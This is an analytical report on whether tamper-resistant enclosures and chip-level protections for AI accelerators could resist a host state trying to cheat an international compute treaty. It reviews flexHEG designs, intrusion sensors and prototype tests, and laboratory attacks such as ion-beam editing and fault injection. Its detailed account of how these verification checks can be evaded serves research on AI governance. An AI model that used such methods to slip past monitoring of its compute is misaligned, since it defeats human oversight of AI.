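# Could tamper-resistant chip enclosures withstand a state? The evidence on physical attack and treaty verification

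## What a treaty would ask of a tamper-resistant chip

A tamper-resistant device is hard to open, alter or copy, even for an owner who can take it to a workshop. Bank cards, payment terminals and games consoles all depend on tamper resistance. AI policy researchers have proposed a more demanding use. The chips that train and run AI systems would report how their owners use them, and governments would rely on those reports to check whether a rival was keeping an international agreement.

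The idea depends on certain features of computing hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 proposed mechanisms, describes computing power as detectable (large training runs draw a great deal of electricity), excludable (exporters can withhold the chips) and quantifiable (in arithmetic operations). Ansari notes that the approaches the European Union, the United States and Britain have tried so far rely on figures that developers report about themselves. Self-reporting may be enough when a regulator has power over the company, but rival states need a more reliable check. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) explores how far the two leading AI powers could cooperate on finding one.

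### Ten thousand signed reports

Suppose a treaty limits the size of AI training runs, and the state being inspected, called the host state, declares that it holds 10,000 accelerators (chips built for the arithmetic of AI, such as the Nvidia H100). Every accelerator regularly issues a signed report of how much it has computed, and the totals stay below the limit. The inspecting party, a rival government or an international body, has to decide whether to believe the reports.

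Each accelerator's circuits are on a die, a single piece of silicon. The die sits inside a package, the housing and wiring that connect it to the rest of the board. Engineers could add a secure enclosure, a barrier around the chip, board, server or whole rack that reveals physical intrusion or reacts to it. The root of trust is the small part of the system that holds the first keys and makes the first checks, and every later check depends on it. Flashbots' *ZTEE2 Supply Chains*, an explanation for builders of blockchain systems, describes the usual sequence, in which the hardware carries an embedded signing key, a boot process built around the root of trust checks the firmware (the device's low-level software) at startup, and a report follows.

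An attestation is a signed statement about a chip's identity and software. The chip signs it with a private key that stays inside the chip, and the inspecting party checks the signature with the matching public key, which it recorded in advance. A valid signature proves only that whatever holds the private key produced the message. The inspecting party must infer that the holder is a particular accelerator, in a particular hall, with its circuits unaltered, and only physical protection supports that inference. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes the simplest failure, in which an owner who can read out the key loads it onto a second chip, which can then produce signatures that pass as the first chip's.

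*Secure, Governable Chips* (Aarne, Fist and Withers, 2024), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, found many of the necessary functions in chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia, but warned that the commercial versions do not typically defend against a well-resourced attacker who has the hardware in hand. The trusted execution environment, a walled-off part of a processor that protects code and data in use, shows why. Current designs assume an honest manufacturer and a holder who will not attack the device, according to *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024). A treaty could not rely on the holder in this way, because the holder is the party being checked.

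"Tamper-resistant" is the general term for anything hard to open or alter. A tamper-evident device keeps a trace of intrusion that a later inspection can find, so it is useful only if someone inspects it. A tamper-responsive device detects the intrusion as it happens and acts on it. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes responses ranging from deleting secrets, known as zeroization, to permanent self-destruction. These responses don't depend on an inspection, but they do require working sensors, usually with a power supply. They can also trigger falsely, which becomes a daily nuisance in a cluster of thousands of devices. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* defines "tamper-proof" as protection that no relevant attacker can defeat, so the same enclosure might be tamper-proof against smugglers but only tamper-resistant against a state.

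### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

The most developed proposal of this kind is called flexHEG, for flexible hardware-enabled guarantee. David "davidad" Dalrymple came up with the concept, and the *flex HEGs memo* (2024) already described its central part, then called a "compliance processor". In April 2025, a three-part study for ARIA, a British government research funder, set out the design at length. In the third part, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) write that the technology's most distinctive advantages are in international governance.

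*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a small auxiliary chip, the guarantee processor, that sits between the accelerator and the outside world and can read the data and instructions that pass in and out. It encrypts and authenticates that traffic, and it combines its records with those of other guarantee processors into an abstract claim, for instance that a developer trained a model with fewer than a stated number of operations. The claim leaves the building without the underlying details. Both chips sit in a secure enclosure. If a separate detection system senses an intrusion, it wipes the chips' secrets, including the private key that signs the claims, and it may also blow many microscopic fuses so that the accelerator never works again. The design would be open source so that every party could search it for back doors.

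How strong the enclosure must be depends on its purpose in the treaty. Petrie and Aarne (2025) argue in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that tamper evidence is enough for verification, where the aim is to learn what the chips have done. A guarantee about future use is harder to enforce. If a host state promises that its accelerators will never run certain workloads and later abandons the treaty, a broken seal would reveal the tampering but not prevent those workloads. The enclosure must therefore disable the accelerator before the attackers get through.

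Petrie and colleagues want enclosures that resist even highly motivated states. Petrie and Aarne, in the technical volume of the same study, think that such states can probably compromise the best enclosures now available, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate. They therefore propose requiring only that cheating cost more than it gains, not that enclosures be perfect. That standard is reasonable, but applying it means comparing the cost of cheating with the gain, and both are unknown.

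Ordinary maintenance is a further complication, because people will have legitimate reasons to open the enclosures. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, which was interrupted 466 times in 54 days; Meta traced 78% of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed hardware faults. A barrier around a whole rack is easier to fit than one around each chip, but it is more likely to contain something that needs repair, and one successful entry exposes everything inside. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper, proposes relying more on guards, access control and inspection of the wiring, so that nobody needs to examine the silicon in depth.

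### The host state as adversary

Most tamper-resistant products face thieves, pirates or competitors. A treaty chip would face the host state, which owns the chips and decides who enters the building. The state can buy spare chips and destroy them while practising an attack. Its semiconductor industry may have failure-analysis laboratories, which open faulty chips to find out what went wrong. These laboratories have the tools an attacker would want, including the focused ion beam (FIB), which cuts and deposits material at nanometre scale. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* reports that such instruments are getting cheaper. The state may also have a foundry, or chip factory. Petrie and Aarne imagine a secret effort involving hundreds of specialists. They add that a state that helps design the enclosure could steer the design towards a weakness that only its own laboratories can exploit.

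*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* treats the short working life of accelerators, around three years, as a defence, because a new generation could fix old vulnerabilities and force attackers to start again. A treaty might weaken that defence if it slowed the replacement of chips, since the same design would stay in service, and under attack, for longer.

In the CNAS report, Aarne, Fist and Withers classify settings by how much effort attackers make and how much they mind being caught. In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and are very averse to discovery. In a covertly adversarial setting, they will spend substantial resources but still want to stay hidden. In an openly adversarial setting, they spend very heavily and do not care who finds out. A host state inside a treaty belongs to the covert setting, since a state willing to cheat openly could leave the treaty. Once it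 leaves, it moves to the open setting.

The need for secrecy makes cheating harder. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), observes that this need reverses the usual complaint in computer security, that the defender must succeed every time and the attacker only once. A covert cheater loses if inspectors catch it once. It has to hide the opened enclosures and the laboratory, and keep several hundred people quiet for years.

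Suppose the host state has altered *k* of its 10,000 accelerators, and inspectors examine *n* at random and recognise each altered chip they examine with probability *d*. The chance of at least one discovery is then about 1 − (1 − *nd*/10,000)^*k*. If the state has altered 100 chips and inspectors examine 300 with perfect accuracy (*d* = 1), the chance is about 95%. It falls to 26% if they recognise only one altered chip in ten. If the state needs only five altered chips, the chance is 14% even with perfect inspection. Ten independent rounds would raise this to about 78%, provided that the state cannot swap out the five chips before the inspectors arrive, or write them off as lost. The chance of discovery therefore depends heavily on *d*, which depends on the quality of the physical protection, and on *k*, which depends on what the state hopes to gain by cheating.

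### Four goals

One goal of an attack is to extract the private key of a declared accelerator. Other hardware can then use the key to keep issuing reports of compliant activity while the accelerator does something else. Extraction may well destroy the chip, in which case the host state would have to explain why it is missing, but the key would still work unless the inspecting party revoked it.

A cheater can also bypass a check without extracting the key. Petrie and Aarne mention resetting a counter of operations, and disturbing the supply voltage just as the root of trust tests a firmware signature, so that the test wrongly passes. The resulting report is false but carries the chip's genuine signature.

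Opening and resealing an enclosure is often only a step towards one of these, but it deserves separate treatment because tamper evidence is meant to detect it. The attacker succeeds if a later inspection finds no sign of tampering, no matter how long the work took or how many enclosures were used up in practice.

The last goal is to substitute another chip, either a counterfeit or a part from the right production line with a secret change in its design. The attacker may never need to touch a finished enclosure. According to Flashbots, as many as 10 parties have access to a chip between manufacture and delivery. In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) examined countermeasures from design through production and found that no single technique protects sufficiently. When the attacker is a state, Ansari considers a back door in the design, copied across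 a whole production run, a more serious threat than attacks on individual chips.

A reusable break is an attack that, once worked out or carried out on one device, defeats many others with little extra effort. The standard example is a firmware flaw. Petrie and Aarne give a subtler one: if the enclosure works by locking up firmware that the accelerator needs to run, and that firmware is the same on every chip, an attacker who steals one copy can unlock them all. With other attacks, the attacker must start again on each chip because each has its own key or seal.

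Ansari argues that states could not do this in bulk because editing or probing thousands of chips one by one would be economically implausible, but he offers no measurements. At one chip per day, a single laboratory bench would need 27 years to get through 10,000 accelerators, but fifty benches would need less than seven months. Judging whether bulk tampering is practical would require knowing how many hours each chip takes and what share of chips survive. A cheater may also not need to tamper with thousands of chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* describes a host that splits a forbidden training run across supposedly separate clusters and compromises only the few devices that pass results between them. Petrie and Aarne note that one compromised device may be enough to steal a model's weights.

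### Treaty-grade assurance

Here, treaty-grade assurance means enough confidence for a rival state to rely on the protection when its own security is at stake. No product is labelled treaty-grade, so we assess each piece of evidence with the same questions. Which of the four goals does the protection block, and for how long? How much does it cost per chip to defeat, once the attacker has finished practising? How likely are inspectors to notice the tampering? Can the inspecting party check all this itself, or must it trust the manufacturer or the host state? A seal might be expensive to defeat but still fail on the last question if the only people who know how to examine it work for the country that made it.

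The evidence on these questions is uneven. Laboratory attacks come closest to measurement because they show what a known team achieved with known tools, though mostly on chips simpler than an accelerator. Certification schemes rate the effort of an attack on a common scale, but every scale has a maximum rating. Consoles, phones and payment terminals have withstood large numbers of attackers for years, which shows how long protections can last, but few of those attackers had a state's budget. Nuclear seals have been used in real inspections where the owner of the sealed goods was the suspect. Experiments with counterfeit and modified chips bear directly on *d*. The record of what intelligence services have done to protected hardware shows only the minimum they can do, because their best work presumably stays secret. Expert estimates have to fill the remaining gaps, which are wide. According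 to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms*, engineers have not yet extensively tested the existing protections on the high-performance chips that train AI.

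## How enclosures detect intrusion, and how prototypes did in tests

The published tests of secure enclosures cover circuit boards and ordinary computers, which are easier to protect than a rack of accelerators. They still give some idea of how small an intrusion the sensors can detect and how often harmless changes set them off.

In most tamper-responsive enclosures, a sensor measures a physical property of the barrier or of the space inside it. A small circuit compares the reading with a reference from the factory and erases the device's secrets if the two differ by more than a set threshold. Obermaier and Immler (2018) report in *The Past, Present, and Future of Physical Security Enclosures* that for decades manufacturers ran this circuit from a battery so that it still worked when the device was switched off. They argue that the battery limits the protection because it supplies too little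 power for a sensitive measurement. Both were developing a battery-free alternative at the time, so they had a stake in the argument.

### Conductive meshes

A traditional barrier is a mesh of thin conducting tracks, folded back and forth to cover the whole surface. The monitoring circuit measures their resistance. If a drill cuts a track, the current stops, and if it presses two tracks together, the resistance drops. Some designs also measure capacitance, the charge that two neighbouring tracks hold at a given voltage. Capacitance depends on the distance between the tracks and the material around them, so it can change even if no track breaks.

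The width of the tracks determines the smallest hole that the mesh can detect. Immler, Obermaier and colleagues (2019) calculate this size for two layouts in *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance*. If tracks of width *w* overlap on two layers and leave no gaps, a drill of width 2*w* will always cut one. If the tracks lie side by side with gaps as wide as themselves, the drill must be 3*w* wide to guarantee a cut. A test requirement for payment devices sets the track width at six thousandths of an inch, about 0.15 mm, so Immler and colleagues take 0.3 mm as the smallest hole their design must detect.

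To enter unnoticed, an attacker must make a hole narrow enough to miss the mesh's tracks, or locate the tracks and keep current flowing around those the hole will cut. Manufacturers therefore cover the mesh in opaque resin and stack it in several layers, and at least one commercial security module has a layout that differs from device to device. Varying the layout matters most against a state with spare samples, which could otherwise dismantle one enclosure to learn the layout of all the others.

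Making a hole in the enclosure is only the first step of an attack. Immler and colleagues assume that a useful attack would take several 0.3 mm holes, or a single hole of 3 to 6 mm, because exposing a chip's die through a narrow channel several millimetres deep looks impractical. Their assumption seems reasonable for the instruments that most worry treaty designers. A focused ion beam works in a vacuum chamber, so a host state would have to take the chip out of its enclosure to use one, and a mesh does not need nanometre precision to detect that removal.

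### Envelopes that generate the key

A mesh can also produce the secret it protects. A physically unclonable function (PUF) turns random manufacturing variations into a secret specific to one device. Most PUFs are circuits on a die, but in an enclosure PUF the variations are in the barrier, so damaging the barrier destroys the secret.

In Immler and colleagues' design, the factory measures the capacitances between the tracks, derives a key from them and discards the key. It stores only "helper data", which later correct for noise in the measurements. Each time the device starts, an evaluation unit under the cover checks for cut or touching tracks, measures the capacitances again and combines them with the helper data to recreate the key, which then unlocks the device's encrypted secrets. The unit keeps checking the mesh while the device runs. The key does not exist when the device is off,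 so the enclosure needs no battery to monitor the mesh during that time.

The group's first prototype, B-TREPID (2018), was an envelope wrapped around the whole device. When the team pierced it with a 0.3 mm drill, the capacitances shifted and the data inside became unreadable. The envelope needed a special manufacturing process, so for the later version Immler and colleagues used ordinary flexible circuit board, shaped into a cover 140 mm square. They made 115 covers, measured how much the covers varied, and put them through physical attacks and environmental tests. They report that the results support the design. They aimed for protection comparable to level 3 of the four levels in FIPS 140-2, a US government standard for cryptographic modules, and state that they did not aim for absolute security. They considered only attacks that pierce the cover with holes of at least 0.3 mm. They excluded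 attacks that remove the cover whole because, they argue, removal would severely damage it.

An attacker could go undetected by making a change small enough for the helper data to correct as noise. More correction means fewer false alarms in a hot or ageing machine, but also lets larger intrusions through. The attacker could also wait to breach the barrier until the device is running, when the key is present in its circuits. Petrie and Aarne suggest arranging the enclosure so that nobody can reach the relevant wires without first destroying the PUF. They also note that generating the key may take seconds, too slow to stop some attacks, so an enclosure PUF would still need a faster sensor.

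### Radio sensing

Radio waves inside a closed metal case reflect off every surface, and a receiving antenna picks up the sum of those reflections. If someone moves a cable or inserts a probe, the signal changes. *Enclosure-PUF*, a conference talk (Zenger, Holin and Steinschulte), presented this effect as a way to protect off-the-shelf computers without rebuilding them. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (Staat, Tobisch and colleagues, 2021) then measured how well it works by having a robot lower metal needles through ready-made holes in the lid of a case.

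Their system compared signal strength at 500 frequencies between 2 and 9 GHz. For a current strength *a* and a reference strength *b*, it calculated 1 − 2*ab*/(*a*² + *b*²), which is zero when the two are equal and approaches one when they are very different. It then averaged the results over all frequencies to get a single measure of how much the inside of the case had changed.

In an empty aluminium box, the radio system detected needles as thin as 0.1 mm once they had gone in 16 mm. A 0.3 mm needle had almost no effect on the signal for the first 10 mm, because radio fields are weak close to a metal wall. This could be a serious weakness in a real machine, since the main circuit board of the tested server sits near the bottom of the case. Staat and colleagues expect that an attacker could reach the board's underside without disturbing the signal much, and they think only a redesign would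 solve this.

The test ran for ten days on a working Dell server with its fans running. The team switched the processors between idle and full load about every three hours, which changed their temperature by more than 20°C. They inserted needles 1 mm thick to a depth of 40 mm, using 117 of the 170 holes that a needle could enter, and all 117 were in the area that the antennas covered well. Beforehand, they had taken 300 readings under varying load and discarded the 30% of frequencies that fluctuated most.

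With the alarm threshold set just high enough to avoid any false alarms, a laboratory instrument detected insertions at 114 to 116 of the 117 holes. Transceivers costing less than $5 each detected insertions at 90 to 108.

The absence of false alarms during the ten-day test is weak evidence that the system would avoid them in longer use. The team chose the threshold using readings from the same ten days, so the result does not predict how the system would behave on other days. Even if the threshold had been set beforehand, ten days without a false alarm on one machine would be statistically compatible with a rate of up to 0.3 per day (the upper limit at 95% confidence), or 3,000 false alarms a day across 10,000 machines. If an alarm destroyed the accelerator, and a treaty could tolerate losing 1% of accelerators this way over three years, testers would need about 330,000 machine-days without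 a false alarm to show that the system met this limit. That is equivalent to running 1,000 machines for eleven months.

An attacker's best chance against radio sensing is to stay in the blind areas or use materials that barely affect the signal. Staat and colleagues tested only metal needles, and suggest that a plastic needle carrying a very thin wire might be harder to detect. A machine's radio response also drifts as it ages, and the obvious remedy is to update the reference gradually. Staat and colleagues warn that this could allow new attacks. For instance, a host state with years to spare might make its changes slowly enough for the updates to absorb them.

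### Light, heat, voltage and radiation

Designers usually add simpler sensors inside the barrier. *Toward Autonomous Physical Security Defenses Using Machine Learning* (Halak et al.) lists sensors for temperature, light, voltage, pressure and probes, each suited to a particular attack. Petrie and Aarne also list sensors for lasers, radiation and the rate of temperature change.

A light sensor reacts when someone opens the case, so the attacker must work in darkness or under light the sensor does not register. Temperature sensors guard against chilling, which makes some memory hold its contents after the power goes off. To avoid triggering them, an attacker would have to stay within the range the device tolerates and change the temperature slowly. A voltage sensor detects the brief disturbances that can make a security check fail, but may miss one shorter than the interval between its readings.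 Radiation sensors should register X-ray imaging unless the dose stays below their threshold.

All of these thresholds have to allow for the large swings in heat and current in an accelerator's normal operation. Petrie and Aarne recommend many sensors that can each trigger the response alone, so that an attacker cannot defeat them all by disabling one. Each additional sensor is also another possible source of false alarms.

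### After the alarm

Erasing the keys is the mildest response, because the accelerator still works but can no longer sign reports. Petrie and Aarne propose that every accelerator send a regular "all OK" signal, so that inspectors can investigate any that stop sending it.

False alarms would help a cheater hide tampering. If 1% of 10,000 accelerators erase their keys by mistake each year, inspectors should expect about 100 chips without keys, and anything from 80 to 120 would be unremarkable. A host state that ruined ten more in failed attacks could report them as ordinary faults. The inspecting party would have to collect and examine the chips that had lost their keys, so a tamper-responsive system still needs people who can recognise tampering afterwards.

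Permanently disabling the accelerator takes more drastic measures. Petrie and Aarne describe capacitors that charge during normal operation and, when an alarm triggers, discharge enough voltage into the chip to damage it. Engineers could add these to existing designs without changing the main die. Antifuses are tiny connections that start open and close permanently under high voltage. A chip could be designed to work only with a particular pattern of open and closed antifuses, so an alarm would disable it by closing the open ones, but the manufacturer would have to build them in from the start. The most experimental option is nanothermite, a reactive material on the chip's surface that burns hot enough to destroy the circuits beneath it.

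*Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (2025), a talk at the BSides Las Vegas security conference, proposed the cruder method of destroying the chip with a commercial detonator of the kind used in oil wells, at about $9 each. Licensed specialists carried out eight tests on graphics processors, using the Nvidia P100 as the test model. The speaker, a hardware developer named Mehmet, claims that properly positioned detonators reliably destroy critical components, but the results were mixed. Six of the tests used a detonator alone. Two of those pulverised the chip, one knocked it loose, one left it intact, and two were ineffective or unclear. Only one successful test used the proposed arrangement, with the detonator set into a modified heatsink. Mehmet leaves for future work the connection to a tamper sensor and the containment that would let people transport and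 install the device without an explosives licence. The tests therefore provide some evidence on whether a small explosion can destroy a chip, but they did not measure whether it would happen in time or how often it would happen by mistake.

Timing matters for every response. For the protection to work,

*t*(sense) + *t*(decide) + *t*(respond) < *t*(attack),

where the attack time runs from the first detectable contact until the attacker has copied the key or disabled the response. One reading in Staat and colleagues' test took 250 milliseconds with the laboratory instrument and 700 with the cheap transceivers. Their system averaged ten readings, so a completely fresh average would take about 2.5 or 7 seconds. They had not tried to make it fast, and a few seconds may be enough against someone drilling slowly through a metal case. It would be too long if an attacker who had practised on spare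 enclosures knew exactly which connection to cut. Petrie and Aarne think that active sensors can respond in something closer to milliseconds.

The sensors and the response also need power, which the host state controls. Staat and colleagues conclude that their system must treat any loss of power as a possible intrusion. A power cut would therefore wipe every enclosure in the building that lacked batteries.

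Immler and colleagues describe other problems with batteries in commercial security modules. Monitoring has to start in the factory and continue through shipping, when heat and vibration can cause false alarms, so suppliers send the modules by priority delivery in insulated boxes with gel packs. If the battery runs flat, the module loses its keys. An enclosure PUF avoids these problems because it can check itself when the power returns. But it cannot destroy anything while the power is off, so an attacker could open the enclosure, lose the key and still have a working accelerator. That might be acceptable for verifying past use, but the enclosure would not enforce a promise about future use unless the accelerator needed something only the key could unlock.

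### Fitting an enclosure around an accelerator

Security modules are small and produce little heat. One commercial module that Immler and colleagues examined may operate only between 10 and 35°C. By Petrie and Aarne's figures from April 2025, an Nvidia B200 accelerator gives off up to 1,200 watts, so the 72 accelerators in one of Nvidia's NVL72 racks would produce up to about 86 kilowatts of heat, all of which would have to cross the barrier.

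The barrier can go between the chip and its cooling plate, but then it must be very thin and conduct heat extremely well. If the barrier goes outside the cooling plate, air or liquid has to pass through it. Petrie and Aarne suggest sending air through a metal-coated foam that blocks any straight path inwards, with radio sensing to detect changes in the foam's shape. Liquid cooling could use pipes through the wall with a similar defensive layer. Alternatively, the liquid could circulate in a sealed loop inside the enclosure and pass its heat to a second loop at the boundary, which would avoid an open channel.

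These are proposals without test results. Staat and colleagues' server had fans, but it had no flowing coolant and produced far less than 86 kilowatts of heat. Flowing coolant and that much heat could both add to the background variation, which would require a higher alarm threshold and make small intrusions harder to detect.

Designers also have to decide how much to put inside each enclosure. A barrier around a single chip can be added early in the supply chain and leaves little surface to attack. According to Petrie and Aarne, tampering with logic protected this way would probably take a focused ion beam or similar equipment. They also recommend a second, larger enclosure to keep such tools away from the chip. A tray or rack enclosure can follow standard dimensions, so it would be quicker to develop, but it would have to be opened for repairs more often.

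If each accelerator has a 5% chance of failing in a year, a tray of four has a 19% chance of needing repair that year, and a rack of 72 has a more than 97% chance. Over three years, the rack would lose about ten accelerators. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spares so that nobody has to open the enclosure. At this failure rate, spares would add roughly 15% to the number of accelerators. Their rough guess is that developers might tolerate extra costs of 1 to 2% in typical conditions, 5% to satisfy regulations, and 20% if political and business leaders were committed to the scheme. Spares work better in some networks than in others. In an NVL72, the accelerators connect through a central hub, so the rest can carry on if one fails. Google's TPU accelerators form a grid, where one failure disrupts the routes between its neighbours.

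If repairs are unavoidable, radio sensing has an advantage over a mesh, which cannot be resealed once cut. Staat and colleagues' system can take a new reference after an authorised repair. The inspecting party would need to control that step. Otherwise, the host state could open the case, alter the accelerator and register the result as normal.

The boundary could also be drawn around the whole data centre. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose placing devices on every cable that connects it to the outside world. The devices would record a cryptographic fingerprint of all the traffic, and inspectors could later ask the operator to produce data that match it. Neither side would have to trust a processor made by the other, and nobody would need to seal individual accelerators. The design is still conceptual,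 and it assumes physical monitoring has already prevented secret connections to the outside.

MIRI has outlined how that monitoring might work in a guarded facility, with cheap enclosures, sensors, radio jamming and unannounced hardware inspections. The scheme would tolerate hidden communication at a few kilobits per second, and its parts would cost an estimated 1% or less of the cluster's value. That estimate came from a three-week research project, so it is best treated as a reason to build a prototype. The host state's staff would also work inside the building every day, a weakness that a small enclosure does not have.

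### Enclosures made for AI hardware

Cankaya and colleagues mention tamper-proof enclosures for accelerators as another option and cite "Happel, 2026". That reference is to the website of TamperSec, a company developing such enclosures, not to a research paper. It is not evidence of how the enclosures perform under attack.

TamperSec claims that its enclosure prevents nanometre-scale modifications to chips, and that it stops attackers from extracting confidential data, stealing model weights or disabling governance mechanisms on the chip. An enclosure can prevent nanometre-scale work by keeping the necessary instruments away from the chip, so the first claim is more modest than it sounds. But judging it would require the information that Staat and colleagues gave for their radio system: which attacks the testers tried, the smallest intrusion they detected, and how many false alarms occurred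 under realistic heat and load.

### Who did the attacking

The teams that built the mesh and radio prototypes also chose the attacks used to test them. This is normal for early research, but people who test their own design tend to try the attacks they had in mind when they designed it. Immler and colleagues call their physical attacks exemplary, meaning that they illustrate what the cover can detect. Six of the nine researchers on that project worked at DSO National Laboratories, Singapore's defence research organisation, so the team had state expertise. But it was helping to develop the cover and had no reason to spend years looking for a way past it.

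Staat and colleagues say that their system was not meant to be ready for use. They recommend next producing a complete design with a clear definition of what counts as breaking it, then having a third party that knows exactly how the defence works try its best to defeat it. The robot in their experiment did not have to drill into a live machine or connect its needle to a particular wire, so in those respects its task was easier than a real attack. But the robot also made no attempt to avoid detection, whereas a host state would put most of its effort into doing so.

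An independent state laboratory would probably ruin many enclosures before it opened one without setting off the alarm. A treaty negotiator cannot learn from the prototype tests how many it would ruin, or how quickly it could open the next one once it had learned the method.

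## Laboratory attacks on the silicon itself

Failure-analysis laboratories have instruments that can read signals inside a working die and rewire its circuits. An attacker who gets past an accelerator's enclosure can use them to read the chip's private key or disable the circuit that enforces a treaty limit.

Attackers who want the key need the chip to work only until they have read it, but those who want to bypass a check have to return the accelerator to a server, where it must run at full power for months.

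### What the instruments do

Microprobing is the oldest method. The attacker removes the package, makes small openings in the die's protective coating and touches the wires underneath with fine needles. *Design Principles for Tamper-Resistant Smartcard Processors* (Kömmerling and Kuhn, 1999) describes needles with tips less than 0.1 µm across. The needles can read or override signals on a bus, the shared wires that carry data between a chip's memory and its processor. The attack destroys the original package, but the die can keep working throughout. A complete workstation cost tens of thousands of dollars in 1999, and Kömmerling and Kuhn thought a patient buyer could assemble one from second-hand parts for under $10,000.

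A focused ion beam can reach wires that needles cannot because they are buried under other layers. It cuts through material with charged atoms, usually gallium, and with the right gas it can also deposit metal or insulation. An attacker can cut one wire, connect two others, or bring a buried signal up to the surface where a needle can touch it. These changes are permanent, and the chip can keep working afterwards. In *Tamper Resistance* (1996), Anderson and Kuhn put the price of such a machine at several million dollars. Three years later, Kömmerling and Kuhn put it at less than half a million and said that time on one could be rented for a few hundred dollars an hour. Access to a machine is therefore a small obstacle for a state. The operator also needs a map of the circuit, and reconstructing one takes people who understand chip design.

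Fault injection causes a chip to make an error at a chosen moment, for example while it checks a signature. A brief disturbance of the supply voltage or the clock affects the whole chip, whereas a laser can disturb a few transistors. According to *SoK* (2025), a survey of these attacks, the first laser experiments, in 2002, used a $30 second-hand flashgun and an $8 laser pointer and caused random faults. Later work with better equipment could flip a single chosen bit. *CHERI under Fault Injection* (2026) describes lasers as the most practical way to cause precise, repeatable errors, because an attacker can time the pulses to the nanosecond. The same paper puts the cost of ion-beam fault injection above $100,000 and describes it as impractical for attacks that need many attempts.

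The chip normally survives a laser fault, and the error disappears when the circuit overwrites the affected value. *Shoot on (Core)Sight* (2026) warns that too much energy can trigger a latch-up, an internal short circuit that leaves the chip unresponsive. The attacker also has to find the right spot, and a coarse search can miss it.

Optical probing reads a chip's signals without changing them. Silicon is transparent to infrared light of the right wavelength, so a laser can shine through the back of the die and reflect off the transistors. The voltage on a transistor slightly changes how it absorbs and bends light, which changes the brightness of the reflection. The University of Florida's *Lecture 19 Optical Inspection Applications* (2021) explains two ways to use this effect. The operator can hold the beam on one spot and record the signal there, or scan it across the die and filter for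 a chosen frequency, so that only circuits switching at that frequency show up. In a related method, the operator uses no laser and photographs the faint light that transistors emit when they switch.

These methods need a specialist microscope and a chip that will repeat the same operation, or stay in one state, while the instrument collects enough light. The 2025 study *Chypnosis* lowered a chip's supply voltage to take such readings, using a commercial failure-analysis microscope with a camera cooled to −70°C and typical exposures of five seconds or more. Light leaves no mark on the silicon, so a later inspection of the die might find no evidence of the attack.

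### Smartcards and the first published attacks

Much of the early public evidence comes from pay-TV piracy. Broadcasters put their keys in smartcards, and pirates made money by extracting them. Kömmerling and Kuhn report that from about 1994 attackers reverse-engineered almost every type of smartcard processor in European pay-TV systems.

Anderson and Kuhn had described the methods three years earlier. A Cambridge laboratory had developed a way to strip a chip layer by layer and turn the images into a circuit diagram. It reverse-engineered the Intel 80386, a processor for personal computers, in two weeks, and usually needed about six samples of a chip for an accurate result. Anderson and Kuhn had also heard that pay-TV pirates were using focused ion beams to edit chips. A typical edit disconnected most of a card's processor from the bus but left one counter stepping through the memory addresses,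 so a single needle could read the entire memory.

The chips Kömmerling and Kuhn attacked had features of 0.5 to 1 µm and only two layers of metal wiring. They reported that microprobing took hours or weeks in a specialised laboratory. Attackers often used what they learned from this slow work to develop a cheaper attack that left the card intact, such as disturbing its clock. They could repeat it within seconds on other cards of the same type.

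This sequence may be the best reason to take invasive attacks seriously in a treaty. A host state could destroy dozens of undeclared accelerators while studying them with an ion beam. If it found a fault that it could trigger from outside the package, it could exploit that fault repeatedly on declared chips without opening them.

People publish successful attacks more often than failed ones, so the record is biased. *Physical Tamper Resistance*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook on security engineering, mentions a firm that spent half a million dollars on reverse engineering and failed. Anderson cites this as evidence that some tamper-resistant processors had become fairly good. Still, Anderson and Kuhn report that a senior official at a military agency read their 1996 draft and agreed that chip contents cannot be kept from a capable, motivated opponent, and that a defender could at most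 impose cost and delay.

### Defences on the die

The usual defence against needles is an active shield, a micrometre-scale version of an enclosure's mesh, built into the chip's top metal layers.

Kömmerling and Kuhn found surprising mistakes in commercial shields. On one card processor, the bus ran several micrometres beyond the edge of the mesh, where a needle could reach it. The most serious flaw was that breaking the mesh only set a flag, and the card's software then had to erase the memory. An attacker who had already disabled the processor's instruction decoder could therefore break the mesh without triggering the erasure.

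Better design would fix those mistakes, but an ion beam can also defeat a sound mesh. It can drill between the wires, or cut a window through them and reconnect the loose ends around the hole. Kömmerling and Kuhn wrote that they knew of no really effective short-term protection against carefully planned ion-beam attacks. Christopher Tarnovsky, a chip hacker, later used an ion beam to rewire the mesh of an Infineon security chip and reach its buses.

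Part of the difficulty was specific to smartcards, which have no battery, so an attacker can disable the erasure circuit before switching the chip on. Kömmerling and Kuhn still considered erasure highly effective in larger modules with their own power supply, and an accelerator's enclosure could include one.

On-die sensors detect unusual light, voltage or clock speed. Like sensors in an enclosure, they are prone to false alarms. Anderson and Kuhn describe a family of cards with a detector for slow clocks, because attackers slow the clock to follow a chip step by step. Normal fluctuations at power-up set off the detector so often that the card's operating system stopped using it.

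An attacker can also destroy the sensor first. To counter this, Kömmerling and Kuhn's circuit starts the processor only if the clock sensor works correctly during each reset, so disabling the sensor would take many edits.

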